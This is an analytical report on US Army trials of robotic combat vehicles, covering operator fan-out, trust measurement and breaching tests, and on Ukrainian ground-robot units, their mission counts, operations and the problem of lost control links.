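In July 2024 a platoon from the 1st Squadron, 7th Cavalry, based at Fort Cavazos, Texas, carried out reconnaissance and security missions with four prototype robotic combat vehicles. Soldiers drove the robots remotely from two crewed control vehicles. Lacdan (2024) reports in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* that the platoon concluded it needed a third control vehicle. When the troop went to Fort Irwin in September, it used three control vehicles for four robots.

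Brigadier General Chad Chalfont, the commandant of the Armor School, said the platoon needed the third vehicle to operate effectively and to communicate on different radio networks. The soldiers also had to learn to communicate better with one another while reporting to their company commander. Because they had to do more than steer the robots, the platoon's needs could not be judged by counting drivers alone.

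Each control vehicle handled two robots in July but an average of only 1.33 in September, the opposite of the change the army wanted. Colonel Scott Shaw, who directed the development of new capabilities at Fort Moore, told Lacdan that the army sometimes needed two soldiers for one robot and was working toward one soldier controlling many. One platoon's experience can't establish the right number of control vehicles. A platoon might need only two with more practice, or more than three if it faced heavy jamming.

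### How many robots one person can run

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can keep working "fan-out". Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, developed a simple formula for it in the early 2000s:

fan-out = (time alone / attention time) + 1

Time alone is how long a robot can work usefully before it needs a person. Attention time is how long the person then takes to get it ready to work alone again. The 1 stands for the robot the operator is attending to, which also counts as working.

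Suppose a robot can watch a road alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it is alone, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of three others:

90 / 30 + 1 = 4

The operator finishes with the fourth robot just as the first needs help again.

Now suppose the enemy starts jamming the radio link. The robots get stuck sooner, and the operator needs longer to understand the broken video and send a new instruction. Time alone falls to 20 seconds and attention time rises to 40:

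20 / 40 + 1 = 1.5

The operator can keep only one robot working all the time, because the 20 seconds left in each minute are too short to attend to a second properly.

Adding robots beyond the limit barely increases the work an operator gets from them. The table gives that work as the equivalent number of robots that never have to wait.

| Robots assigned to one operator | Work done in good conditions | Work done under jamming |
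|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

With four robots under jamming, each works for 60 seconds and then waits 100 seconds for its next turn. A robot waiting in the open may still draw fire, which has some value, but it isn't watching the road.

The formula gives a best case because it assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If all four come under fire at once, the last will wait 90 seconds even with a perfect radio link. Mary Cummings and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later added waiting time to the formula, which lowers the result.

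The formula also assumes that one person can do everything a robot needs, but at Fort Moore each gun robot needed a driver and a gunner at the same time. No values in the formula can give a result of two people per robot. When a robot is under continuous remote control, its time alone is close to zero, so the formula gives one robot per driver and omits the gunner.

#### Manpower

A unit with 12 robots would need three operators in good conditions and 12 under jamming, a difference of nine soldiers, or a whole rifle squad. If the unit brings only three operators, most of its robots will stop working properly when the enemy starts jamming, which is likely to be when it needs them most. If it brings 12, nine of them will have little robot work to do on a quiet day.

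Training riflemen as reserve operators would be a reasonable compromise, since the Fort Moore soldiers learned the equipment in a week or two. But riflemen can't do their usual job while they operate a robot, so a commander would have to decide in advance which squads will give up riflemen and which robots to leave parked.

Some robots could save labor. Rainey pointed out that four soldiers normally carry one wounded soldier on a stretcher, whereas a robot could carry four stretchers, with a medic alongside, to a location programmed in advance. That would free up to 16 stretcher-bearers. This was an idea rather than a trial result, but it suggests that robots will save the most labor on jobs that need muscle and little attention. Gun robots need a lot of attention, so they are unlikely to save much labor early on.

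#### Command

In the first example, running four robots takes all of an operator's time. This is a problem for the arrangement Christopher Estrada described for DVIDS, in which an infantry platoon leader at Fort Moore ran the ground vehicles, robot dogs and drones alone from a single tablet. A leader who wants to spend one minute of every two talking to squad leaders and thinking about the enemy has the other minute for robots, which is enough to run two. Under jamming, keeping even one robot working would leave the leader only a third of each minute for everyone else. It would usually be better for someone else to control the robots while the leader commands.

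More autonomy could raise the limit by letting robots work alone for longer. Brigadier General Anthony Gibbs, who leads the army's new autonomy office, wants software that can turn a commander's intent into a plan and adjust the plan as conditions change. A commander could then give a task to a group of robots "much like he or she would a manned formation", according to Breaking Defense's *Army’s autonomy office looks beyond drone, robot platforms to ‘packages of capability’* (2026). This is still a goal, and its success will depend on how long the robots keep doing useful work after they lose the link. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes in good conditions but stops as soon as jamming starts, the unit will still need nearly as many operators in reserve.

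Someone also has to tell the commander what the robots can realistically do. This may fall to the US Army's new robotics technicians, who will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). They could be particularly useful if they are willing to say when a unit has brought too many robots.

### Measuring soldiers' trust

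The army's most ambitious attempt to measure trust during exercises involved 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe its six events in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. A behavioral research laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, ran them as part of a Pentagon program, begun in 2023, to develop ways of measuring calibrated trust.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
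|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned attacks without robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live munition drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and armed robot dog |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used new systems against an opposing force for three weeks, by day and night |
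| Engineering event | 23 | Used a robot dog and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed robot dog (6) |

The soldiers filled in trust questionnaires at these events, often both before and after using a system. The questions concerned situations in which a mistake could kill someone, such as covering fire, protecting a flank and avoiding friendly fire. For some questions, soldiers said whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy", which is more useful for a squad to know than whether AI is trustworthy in general.

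Mezzacappa and colleagues were still collecting and analyzing data when they published the paper, and they don't report how much the soldiers trusted the machines or whether that trust rose or fell. They do report a problem with the questionnaire. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer similarly. If the questionnaire measured trust well, the questions about trust should have formed sensible groups.

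Three of the four groups of questions made some sense: one covered whether the device worked and followed the plan, one its dangers, and one how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, perhaps because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. Averaging the answers into a single trust score would therefore have produced a number with an uncertain meaning. The analysis also used only the three events, with 67 soldiers in total, which is few for this method.

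The live-fire event could have been an especially good test of calibrated trust, because the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones differed in how well they performed, which would have let them check whether trust followed performance. However, the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot dog also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice. If a soldier trusted these machines less afterward, it would be a mistake to call that algorithm aversion, because the soldier would have been learning from experience.

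The researchers also followed a group of soldiers for a month, from before their training until after the force-on-force exercise. Operators wore body cameras, and both operators and commanders wore audio recorders. These recordings may eventually be more informative than the questionnaires, because they can show whether a soldier waited for the drone's report or went ahead without it. Laboratory experiments have found that how people behave toward robots can differ from what they say about robots.

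The paper describes the weapons as having "potential autonomous capabilities", and the virtual experiment was partly meant to show how trust varies with autonomy. At the live events, soldiers may often have been rating equipment that they or a colleague controlled. Soldiers who trust a drone to drop its load when the operator presses a button are mostly trusting its mechanics, so it would be risky to assume that they would also trust software to choose the target.

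### Breaching trials in 2026

In 2026 the army concentrated on breaching, or opening a path through obstacles such as minefields, often under fire. Gibbs put combat engineering first among his office's priorities, ahead of artillery and other fires, and logistics. Breaching is one of the most dangerous jobs in the army, which is a strong reason to give it to machines. Engineers are also less likely to mind losing this task than most other tasks, although they might object if they lost their posts too.

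The Army Reserve set out to compare an ordinary engineer company with a robot-equipped one at Camp Grayling, Michigan, during Exercise Northern Strike 2026. According to *From manned breach to robotic maneuver* (Mashack, An and Walz, 2026), soldiers from the two companies would assess a traditional breach and one with ground robots and drones on time, fuel, manpower and overall effectiveness. This design improves on the Fort Moore trials, which had no comparison unit.

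Their February 2026 article gives no results and describes the comparison partly as finished and partly as still to come. But it lists lower risk to soldiers and a faster advance among the effects of the change, both of which the trial was supposed to test. All three writers work for the Reserve command that was running the comparison.

The result will depend heavily on what the evaluators count as manpower. Suppose an ordinary breach needs 20 engineers at the obstacle, and a robotic one needs 6 operators, 5 technicians and 4 contractors farther back. Counting only the operators would suggest a saving of 14 people, but the real saving is 5. Moving people away from the obstacle would be worthwhile even if the total number stayed the same, because fewer of them would be exposed to fire. The evaluators should therefore report the number of people in danger separately from the number needed.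 They should also use the same obstacle and defenders for both companies, and have each company try both methods, so that they don't mistake a difference in the companies' skill for a difference in equipment.

In August 2026, the army tried many machines on one breaching problem at Fort Bragg, in a project called Sandhills 2.0. Oliverio reports that soldiers planned routes for small Bumblebee drones and flew them, and that other equipment included robotic breaching tools and mine detectors. Autonomy varied a great deal between machines, as the trucks and the counter-drone turret showed. Soldiers and companies collected feedback to guide future purchases, which is sensible but does not measure whether a robotic breach works better than an ordinary one.

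The army plans a more demanding test, of the breaching unit, in early 2027. In July 2026 it chose four companies to build prototypes that are meant to breach complex obstacles and minefields while the enemy is watching and shooting, and to work beyond the operator's line of sight. The test could be very informative about manpower if the defenders are allowed to jam the robots.

### What became of the 2027 plan

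In October 2023 Rainey said that building platoons was "mandatory", according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Moore hosts Human Machine Integration Summit*. The same month, Lieutenant General Rasch hoped to field the first formations within two years of receiving funding (Army Times, *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*, 2023). By March 2025 the target was 2027.

Breaking Defense described the plan as having three overlapping stages. The first platoons would use robots mainly for reconnaissance and for hiding a unit's location, with many soldiers driving them from fairly close by. A second stage, from fiscal 2027 to 2029, would add autonomy, reduce the number of operators and let the robots support attacks with direct fire. The third would add resupply and more ambitious attacks by 2030. Even if the army had met the 2027 date, the first platoons would have needed many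 operators, because most of their robots would have been driven remotely.

The army began cutting back the plan in 2025, when it decided not to award the next contract for its Robotic Combat Vehicle and abandoned the autonomy software it had developed itself. It still hired AeroVironment that fall to supply planning and control software for the first integrated platoons. But in December, Alex Miller, the army's chief technology officer, said it was unclear which of the integrated-formation contracts would continue. Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) reported that the army's head of acquisition would decide in 2026 what was still "useful".

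In February 2026 the army opened Gibbs's office, which took over much of the work. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) lists autonomy for whole formations as the office's top priority. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Judy, who had helped lead the integrated-formation project, now ran the team for resupply and protection. Another team took reconnaissance and breaching. But by May, Gibbs was describing reconnaissance, overwatch (covering other troops from a good firing position) and keeping contact with crewed units as still in the research phase. The Fort Moore platoon was built for similar tasks.

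Gibbs said the army had wound down the Robotic Combat Vehicle because of its cost and doubts about whether it could survive on a battlefield full of cheap attack drones. The army now wanted more robots, cheap enough that it could accept losing them. That makes fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control, even more important, because a unit with many cheap robots will run out of operators before it runs out of robots.

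When Gibbs presented the new office in Detroit, someone who had worked on army robots for years asked whether it was "just another reset". Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* reports that Gibbs pointed to better technology, a new way of buying and greater urgency. He also cited $49 billion of venture capital investment in defense and related technology in 2025, about double the 2023 figure. The investment means the army will have more suppliers to choose from, but it is much weaker evidence that a robot will keep up with infantry in a wood.

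The October 2026 order to create an autonomy command raised the program's standing but did not clearly restore the original plan. The command is the Futures and Concepts Command under a new name (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*). The order also required the army to put one office in charge of buying its most important autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Oliverio reports that the priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, include breaching, reconnaissance and teams of crewed and uncrewed systems. The army's 2026 budget request also included an "Autonomy Formation" effort for armored and infantry units.

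So the army seems to have absorbed the 2027 plan into a broader program without formally canceling it. Some robots may well reach ordinary units in 2027, but the standard infantry and armor platoons that Rasch's office described now look unlikely that year. Miller was optimistic in October, saying that if a Coco robot, a small sidewalk food-delivery machine, can get from one place to another, "surely your Army can figure this out" (Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026)). But delivery robots travel on flat sidewalks and don't face jamming or gunfire.

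### Uncrewed aircraft and Chinese exercises

Pilots have gone further than infantry in working with machines that steer themselves, partly because the air has fewer obstacles. In July 2025 the US Air Force announced that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones during air combat training in Florida. This is a better ratio of machines to people than the cavalry platoon's, although it was achieved in training rather than combat. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has also found a promising way to study trust in flight. In tests it described in 2021, a pilot in the back seat of a jet managed a simulated battle while AI appeared to fly the aircraft. In the first flights, a safety pilot in the front seat actually moved the controls as the AI instructed. Researchers recorded how often the pilot in the back looked outside to check on the AI. Counting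 these glances would still be a better measure of reliance than asking pilots how they felt, and the army could similarly record how often operators check their screens.

Chinese exercises have shown robots in similar roles, but the public evidence is mostly film from state media. During an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese troops demonstrated a robot dog with a rifle on its back. A soldier told state television that it could replace people in a unit for reconnaissance and attacking targets. In 2025 the broadcaster showed larger four-legged robots, which it called wolves, training alongside infantry and drones. The films show that the Chinese army is practicing with such machines and wants people to know it. They are poor evidence of how many operators the robots need, how much they do on their own or how often they break down, because a broadcaster can leave out failed runs. This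 makes them less useful to other armies than an American trial that ends with three broken drones.

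## Ground robots in Ukrainian units

Ukrainian ground robots carry supplies and wounded soldiers while Russian drone pilots try to destroy them, a danger that the American trials lacked. But the Ukrainian evidence is less systematic, because it includes no comparison unit and comes mostly from commanders, officials and Ukrainian media, who want recruits, donations and foreign support and have to keep some facts secret. People steered nearly all the robots by remote control, so the accounts are little evidence of how soldiers rely on AI.

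### Companies and platoons

Ukraine decided in early 2025 to form robot units inside its combat brigades, after tests that began the previous summer, according to its Ministry of Defence's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine are forming military units*.

The 3rd Assault Brigade has one of the most developed arrangements for using ground robots. In *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, Liuksikov (2025) interviewed Mykola Zinkevych, who commands NC13, the brigade's company of armed robots. Zinkevych said each battalion had its own robot platoon, mostly for supply and evacuation. The brigade also had two robot companies, Nova for supply and evacuation and NC13 for attacks.

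The brigade separates these jobs because they require different skills. Supply robots mostly follow established routes to known positions, whereas NC13 might destroy a shelter one day and ambush Russian supply vehicles the next. A gun robot's operator also has to know how to use a machine gun and how to use it through software.

NC13 grew out of a platoon in an assault battalion. Zinkevych evacuated casualties and led an assault group before his battalion commander moved him to work with robots in about May 2024, he told Tucha (2026) in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. The corps announced the new company on September 2, 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Launches New Unit of Strike-Capable Robotic Ground Systems*.

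According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat* (2026), a single company in the brigade uses some robots for supply, others for evacuation and others for fire support. The company began as a pilot unit for testing robots in combat, and it reports faults directly to the manufacturers. One of the brigade's battalions has also released footage of its soldiers recovering damaged robots (Litnarovych, *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their “Wounded” Robot Comrade From the Frontline*).

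The 3rd Assault Brigade's methods have spread mainly through people who served or trained with it. One of Zinkevych's former subordinates now commands the robot company of the 53rd Mechanized Brigade, and another veteran of the brigade leads a robot platoon in the 125th. NC13 also trains other brigades' soldiers in courses that last a month and a half.

The number of Ukrainian units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 230 by mid-2026, but many had only just started. Andrei Kushniarou, who commands the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* that most brigades had no specialized robot unit. A soldier from the 93rd Brigade said there was no doctrine, only the experience of certain successful units. The 3rd and 25th Brigades are therefore examples of what a brigade can do, but they are probably not typical.

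### How a mission works

A Kyiv Post reporter visited the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot operations base on November 28, 2025. An officer accompanied the reporter, and the unit checked the article for security leaks but did not change it.

In the operations center, Marta Khlivnushko watched more than 25 video feeds from ground robots and air drones and helped the commander, who uses the callsign Shorokh, understand what was happening. The command group decided whether to send a robot, redirect it or give it another task. Operators at other screens steered the robots. When one got stuck on something they couldn't identify from the video, they spun its tracks in the mud until it came free.

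Evacuating one wounded soldier by robot typically involves at least half a dozen parts of the brigade, including the robot operators, the drone crews, the frontline troops and the medical post that receives the casualty. A flying drone always checks the route ahead of the robot. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer into targets using the onboard camera, often fly overhead to attack anyone who tries to ambush the robot. Sometimes a second ground robot carrying jammers goes with it. The evacuation usually takes about three hours.

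A platoon commander in the 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade said in Ukrinform's *Platoon commander explains how Ukraine’s 123rd Territorial Defense Brigade adapts ground drones* that supply and evacuation robots can work alone, but that armed robots do better alongside air drones and infantry.

Battalion commanders plan the attacks. In December 2025 Zinkevych said he wanted them to plan the robots' part first and then decide the infantry's part based on the results. This was a goal for 2026. He described the robot attacks up to then as isolated cases that he wanted to turn into a system.

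#### Who answers for a failure

In these accounts, commanders say a lot about repairing robots but very little about who is responsible when one fails. Under ordinary military command, the officer who approved the mission would be held responsible for the failure. But a robot carrying ammunition may fail to arrive because the operator drove it into a ditch, a drone crew missed an approaching FPV drone, or the battery was bad. These are different people's mistakes, and the officer may have been unable to prevent any of them.

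Slow delivery causes some failures. Zinkevych said a robot bought by the state usually took four to eight months to get from the manufacturer to a combat unit, although needs at the front changed every two months. An operator may therefore lose a robot mainly because its range was already too short when it arrived. Crews clearly cause other failures. Kushniarou had seen operators use the same supply route for half a year, which made it easy for Russian drone pilots to find them. But without a doctrine, it would be hard to say which rule those operators had broken, and many had received little training.

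### Counting missions

The ministry's figures show very fast growth in 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Ground robot missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| March | More than 9,000 |
| May | About 14,000 |
| August | More than 25,000 |
| October | 31,398 |
| January to November | 203,019 |

Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) reports the October figure, which covers supply and evacuation. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, notes that it is over four times the January figure. Ukrinform's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026) gives the total for the first 11 months, which UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* attributes to the Ministry of Defense. The March figure includes combat missions, and the August figure,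 from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, seems to as well. The months are therefore not perfectly comparable, but that difference can't explain a fourfold rise.

A mission count doesn't show how much the robots delivered or how many of them came back. Officials have also overstated what it shows. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that robots had saved lives more than 22,000 times, counting each mission on which a robot went instead of a soldier, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*. His claim would be right only if a soldier would have died on every one of those missions.

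NC13's claim of 6,000 lives saved has the same problem. Zinkevych told Tucha that the figure counts people whom robots replaced on strike missions. Destroying a dugout, for example, can take up to eight soldiers, and NC13 sent two explosive robots instead. At eight soldiers a mission, the unit would have needed 750 missions to reach 6,000. It reports over 400 strikes, over 60 assaults and special operations, and 103 sabotage missions, which come to about 560 even if none overlap. Some missions must have counted for more than eight soldiers, or the unit included other work. The unit could also have counted the same soldier many times. The figure is a rough measure of dangerous work avoided rather than an estimate of deaths prevented.

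### Three operations

#### Two prisoners in Kharkiv region

In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade sent several small explosive robots toward a Russian position in Kharkiv region. Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* describes a video of the attack. The remote-controlled robots drove through a valley, each carrying 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives. An air drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way. One robot drove in and exploded while the others waited. The soldiers in the trench then held up a piece of cardboard with a message that they wanted to surrender. Two Russians climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

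Zinkevych told Liuksikov that the brigade had sent the robots to destroy the shelters so that infantry could attack, not to take prisoners. The robots carried out the assault alone, but soldiers still had to hold the ground. After the surrender, the infantry occupied the position within 15 minutes without firing a shot.

The two Russians may have survived because people were controlling the robots remotely. The operators could read the cardboard sign on the video and keep the other robots back. An autonomous robot ordered to destroy the shelter would have had to recognize the sign as a surrender, a situation its designers might never have considered.

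#### A machine gun at an intersection

Also in 2025, NC13 used one armed robot to hold a contested intersection for about 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) identifies it as a Droid TW 12.7, which carries a 12.7mm machine gun. Drones watched constantly from overhead, and when they detected Russian movement, the robot's remote operator received the targeting data. The robot weighed 500 to 600 kilograms and had thermal cameras, protection against jamming and a receiver for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

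The robot needed servicing every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. Each time, something else presumably had to guard the intersection, even if only the drones. Covering the gun around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take at least three operators, and the drones needed crews as well. The main gain was that none of these people had to sit in a trench at the intersection.

Accounts differ on the date. Small Wars Journal puts the operation in the summer, while Kyiv Post, citing the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi, gives late October and early November, which is too short a period for a 45-day operation. Summer seems more likely, since Zinkevych lists this operation before the July assault. The only sources for the operation's length are the brigade and its corps, and the officer who confirmed it to Kyiv Post serves in the same brigade. It would be useful to know how many attacks the robot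 stopped, because the operation is much weaker evidence of the robot's effectiveness if the Russians mostly avoided it.

#### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

By the fall of 2026 the Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, was using robots in Operation Vivaldi, its offensive around Lyman. Zinkevych's unit used heavy bomber drones to drop explosive robots behind Russian lines, a tactic that LB.ua's *Вдалося імітувати атаку штурмової групи* (2026) calls a first. The article's headline quotes him as saying they had managed to imitate an assault group's attack, so robots also served as decoys. Other robots cleared 30 kilometers of mined ground in two nights, a job that sappers would otherwise have done, according to UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi*.

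In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported a much larger attack by the corps. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* gives their count of the 28 robots:

| Number of robots | Weapon |
|---|---|
| 2 | Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher |
| 18 | Two AT4 anti-tank launchers each |
| 8 | Explosives, to detonate at the Russian position |

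The mix of weapons suggests that the two grenade launchers could keep the defenders down from up to 2,200 meters away, the AT4s could then hit their shelters, and the explosive robots could finish the attack in the trenches. But each AT4 fires only once, so after 36 shots and eight explosions, only the two grenade launchers could still have fired.

The attack failed. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) places it near the Chornyi Zherebets river and reports the Russian claim that FPV drones and air-dropped munitions stopped the robots. Russian channels have an interest in saying so, but Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026), published in a Ukrainian outlet that had no reason to invent a defeat, also concludes that the Russian drones won. The details are less certain because they come from the Russian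 side, which was under attack.

24 Канал emphasizes that no Ukrainian infantry took part and so none died. That is an advantage over a failed infantry assault. Kyiv Post reported a base price of about $22,000 for the brigade's robots in 2025, so losing all 28 would have cost around $600,000 plus the weapons. But the defeat suggests that a large group of slow vehicles is an easy target for drones, with or without people aboard. In May 2026 the 100th Mechanized Brigade had succeeded with only three robots. One distracted the defenders while another took 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter. A few cases can't show that small groups work better, since the defenses may have been quite different.

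### Which assault and which surrender came first

Ukrainian units and officials have announced several firsts, and some of them contradict each other.

| Date | What happened | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The Khartiia Brigade attacked north of Kharkiv with ground robots and air drones | First assault by machines alone |
| July 2025 | The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots took two prisoners | First confirmed successful assault by machines alone |
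| January 2026 | Three Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman | Probably the first surrender to a ground robot |
| April 2026 | Zelensky announced the capture of a position whose defenders surrendered | First position captured by machines alone |
| November 2026 | The Third Army Corps attacked with 28 robots | First assault by ground robots alone |

Khartiia has the best claim to the first assault. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault* describes its attack as partly a test of the machines, and The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* dates the country's first confirmed ground robot combat mission to the same month. The 3rd Assault Brigade's statement, quoted in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Ground Drones Are Ushering in a New Era*, can be right only if Khartiia's attack was unsuccessful or unconfirmed,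 but Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* reports that Khartiia's robots cleared a Russian trench. The 3rd Assault Brigade has a stronger claim to the first known assault in which robots took prisoners and infantry then occupied the position.

The July 2025 surrender also came before the one that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the likely first. The difference between the two cases seems small. The two Russians in July arguably surrendered to ground robots and an air drone together, while the three in January surrendered to a ground robot. Surrenders to flying drones go back to 2022.

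bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine seizes Russian position without using soldiers in a battlefield first* (2026) repeats Zelensky's claim, but 404 Media found it unclear which mission he meant, so nobody can compare it properly with the earlier ones. The November attack was probably the largest of its kind. Calling it the first is hard to justify when the same article mentions the three-robot assault in May.

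In all these claims, "without soldiers" means without soldiers at the point of attack. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots* reports that, after another such operation near Kupiansk, Khartiia itself pointed out that the operation shown in the footage involved dozens of its people, including planners, operators, engineers and mechanics.

### Remote control and lost links

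RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the robots as mostly remotely operated, with some autonomous functions for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions identified by software. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added software that helps operators detect people and movement. In these examples, the software finds or marks a possible target and a person decides what to do.

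24 Канал writes that the robots in Operation Vivaldi moved toward their targets "autonomously" after the bomber drones dropped them, but doesn't explain what that means. The robots may have navigated by themselves, or they may have driven on their own tracks with a person steering.

The clearest example of autonomous driving came at the end of November 2026. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a robot of the National Guard's Argos company covered almost 20 kilometers with no one steering. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and the robot followed the resulting map while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. The robot drove itself but did not choose its destination or a target. A new crater or fallen tree could make the map wrong, and reusing a scanned route would recreate the habit that Kushniarou warned about.

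Driving is still a good task to automate because it takes so much time. One Ukrainian soldier said that his unit's Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours a trip. If October's 31,398 missions took as long, Ukrainian soldiers spent about 154,000 hours on them, enough to occupy more than 900 operators full-time. This is only a rough estimate because it is based on one robot.

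#### When the link fails

A remotely driven robot is only as reliable as its connection. Starlink is the standard way to control one at a distance, although most robots come without a terminal, so units have to add one themselves. Radio can fail because of jamming, weather or terrain. It is less reliable on the ground than in the air because hills and trees block the signal. A fiber-optic cable can't be jammed, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast can cut it. Crews therefore keep backup radios and use air drones to relay the signal.

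Some of the interference comes from the Ukrainian side. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that the radio controls of some foreign-made robots stopped working when a friendly drone flew nearby. Young and Winstead warned of the same problem at Fort Moore.

The commanders' accounts don't include losses from the 2026 Starlink outage, so its effect on ground robots is unclear. Jamming usually affects one area, but a satellite outage could disconnect robots in many brigades at once, including those carrying wounded soldiers. Unless its operator had a working radio as a backup, a robot would be stuck in the open until the connection returned. A robot that followed a stored map might keep going, which is another reason to favor the Argos company's method, at least for unarmed vehicles.

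Stopping can be dangerous for a robot even when its control link works. Reporters from the German broadcaster DW watched the Kara-Dag Brigade send out several supply robots one night. One halted halfway because someone had spotted a Russian drone. About an hour later a drone attacked it, and people at the company's control point could see its cargo burning. The other deliveries got through, and the commander expected that mechanics could repair the damaged robot. The account covers only one night, but it is more convincing than most edited footage because outsiders saw both the failure and the successes.

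### Russian robots

Russia also uses ground robots on a large scale. In November 2025, Kyiv Post described Russian use as only experimental. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) counted more than 3,000 Russian robots hit that year by September 2026, over 500 of them in August. By late November the number had passed 4,000, according to *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026).

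The Ukrainian General Staff's separate tally stood at 3,213 on November 23. It is the lower of the two, even though it covers the whole period since 2022. The difference may come from what they count. A robot that drones hit on two different days could appear twice in a count of hits, and a damaged robot that the Russians later repaired might not appear in a count of losses. Even the lower number means that Russia has fielded thousands of robots.

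The Lowy Institute reports that Russia is also developing armed robots and robots that carry and launch FPV drones. But the Ukrainian side says that robot losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armored vehicles for supply runs again, though it has an interest in believing this. If the claim is true, Russian units had come to rely on the robots for supply runs.

### What the infantry depend on

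Ukrainian infantry have come to rely on robots for supplies, at least in the best-equipped brigades. Shorokh told Kyiv Post that his unit supplied the whole 3rd Assault Brigade using only ground robots, which moved up to 370 tons in a month. Colonel Anatolii Kulykivskyi put the robots' share of the brigade's frontline logistics at 70 percent, according to the Lowy Institute. These claims don't quite agree, but they may describe different months or different parts of the journey. On either account, robots would have carried most of the brigade's food and ammunition at the front.

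Units have also started to plan around robots. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, robots clear mines and barbed wire before soldiers cross open ground. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation expects trenches to become wider, smoother and better covered so that robots can move through them. Such trenches would be a lasting sign that units depend on robots, since the infantry would have to dig more than they need for themselves.

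Ukrainian units use ground robots largely out of necessity. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported that frontline units often had only 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength and that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometers of front. Units can't send trucks instead, because drones and artillery destroy them on the way. A platoon may therefore get its water by robot because it has no other way, even if it doesn't trust the robot very much.

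Reliability also varies a great deal. One Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough ground. At that rate, a unit that sends three robots with the same load has only about a 49 percent chance that at least one arrives:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

A commander can accept those odds of failure when robots carry ammunition, by sending more robots or sending them earlier, but every failure is an emergency when the robot is carrying a wounded soldier.

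The best evidence on evacuation comes from Sofia Menichuk, a former frontline medic who runs a treatment point for the 3rd Assault Brigade. She told Kyiv Post that robots evacuate about 80 percent of the brigade's wounded. They are quieter than a car, raise less dust and are harder to see, and they can drive right up to most fighting positions, where a pickup might have to stop dozens of meters short. She also said that robots sometimes break down, get stuck or get hit. Her trust in them seems fairly well calibrated, since she can explain their failures as well as their advantages.

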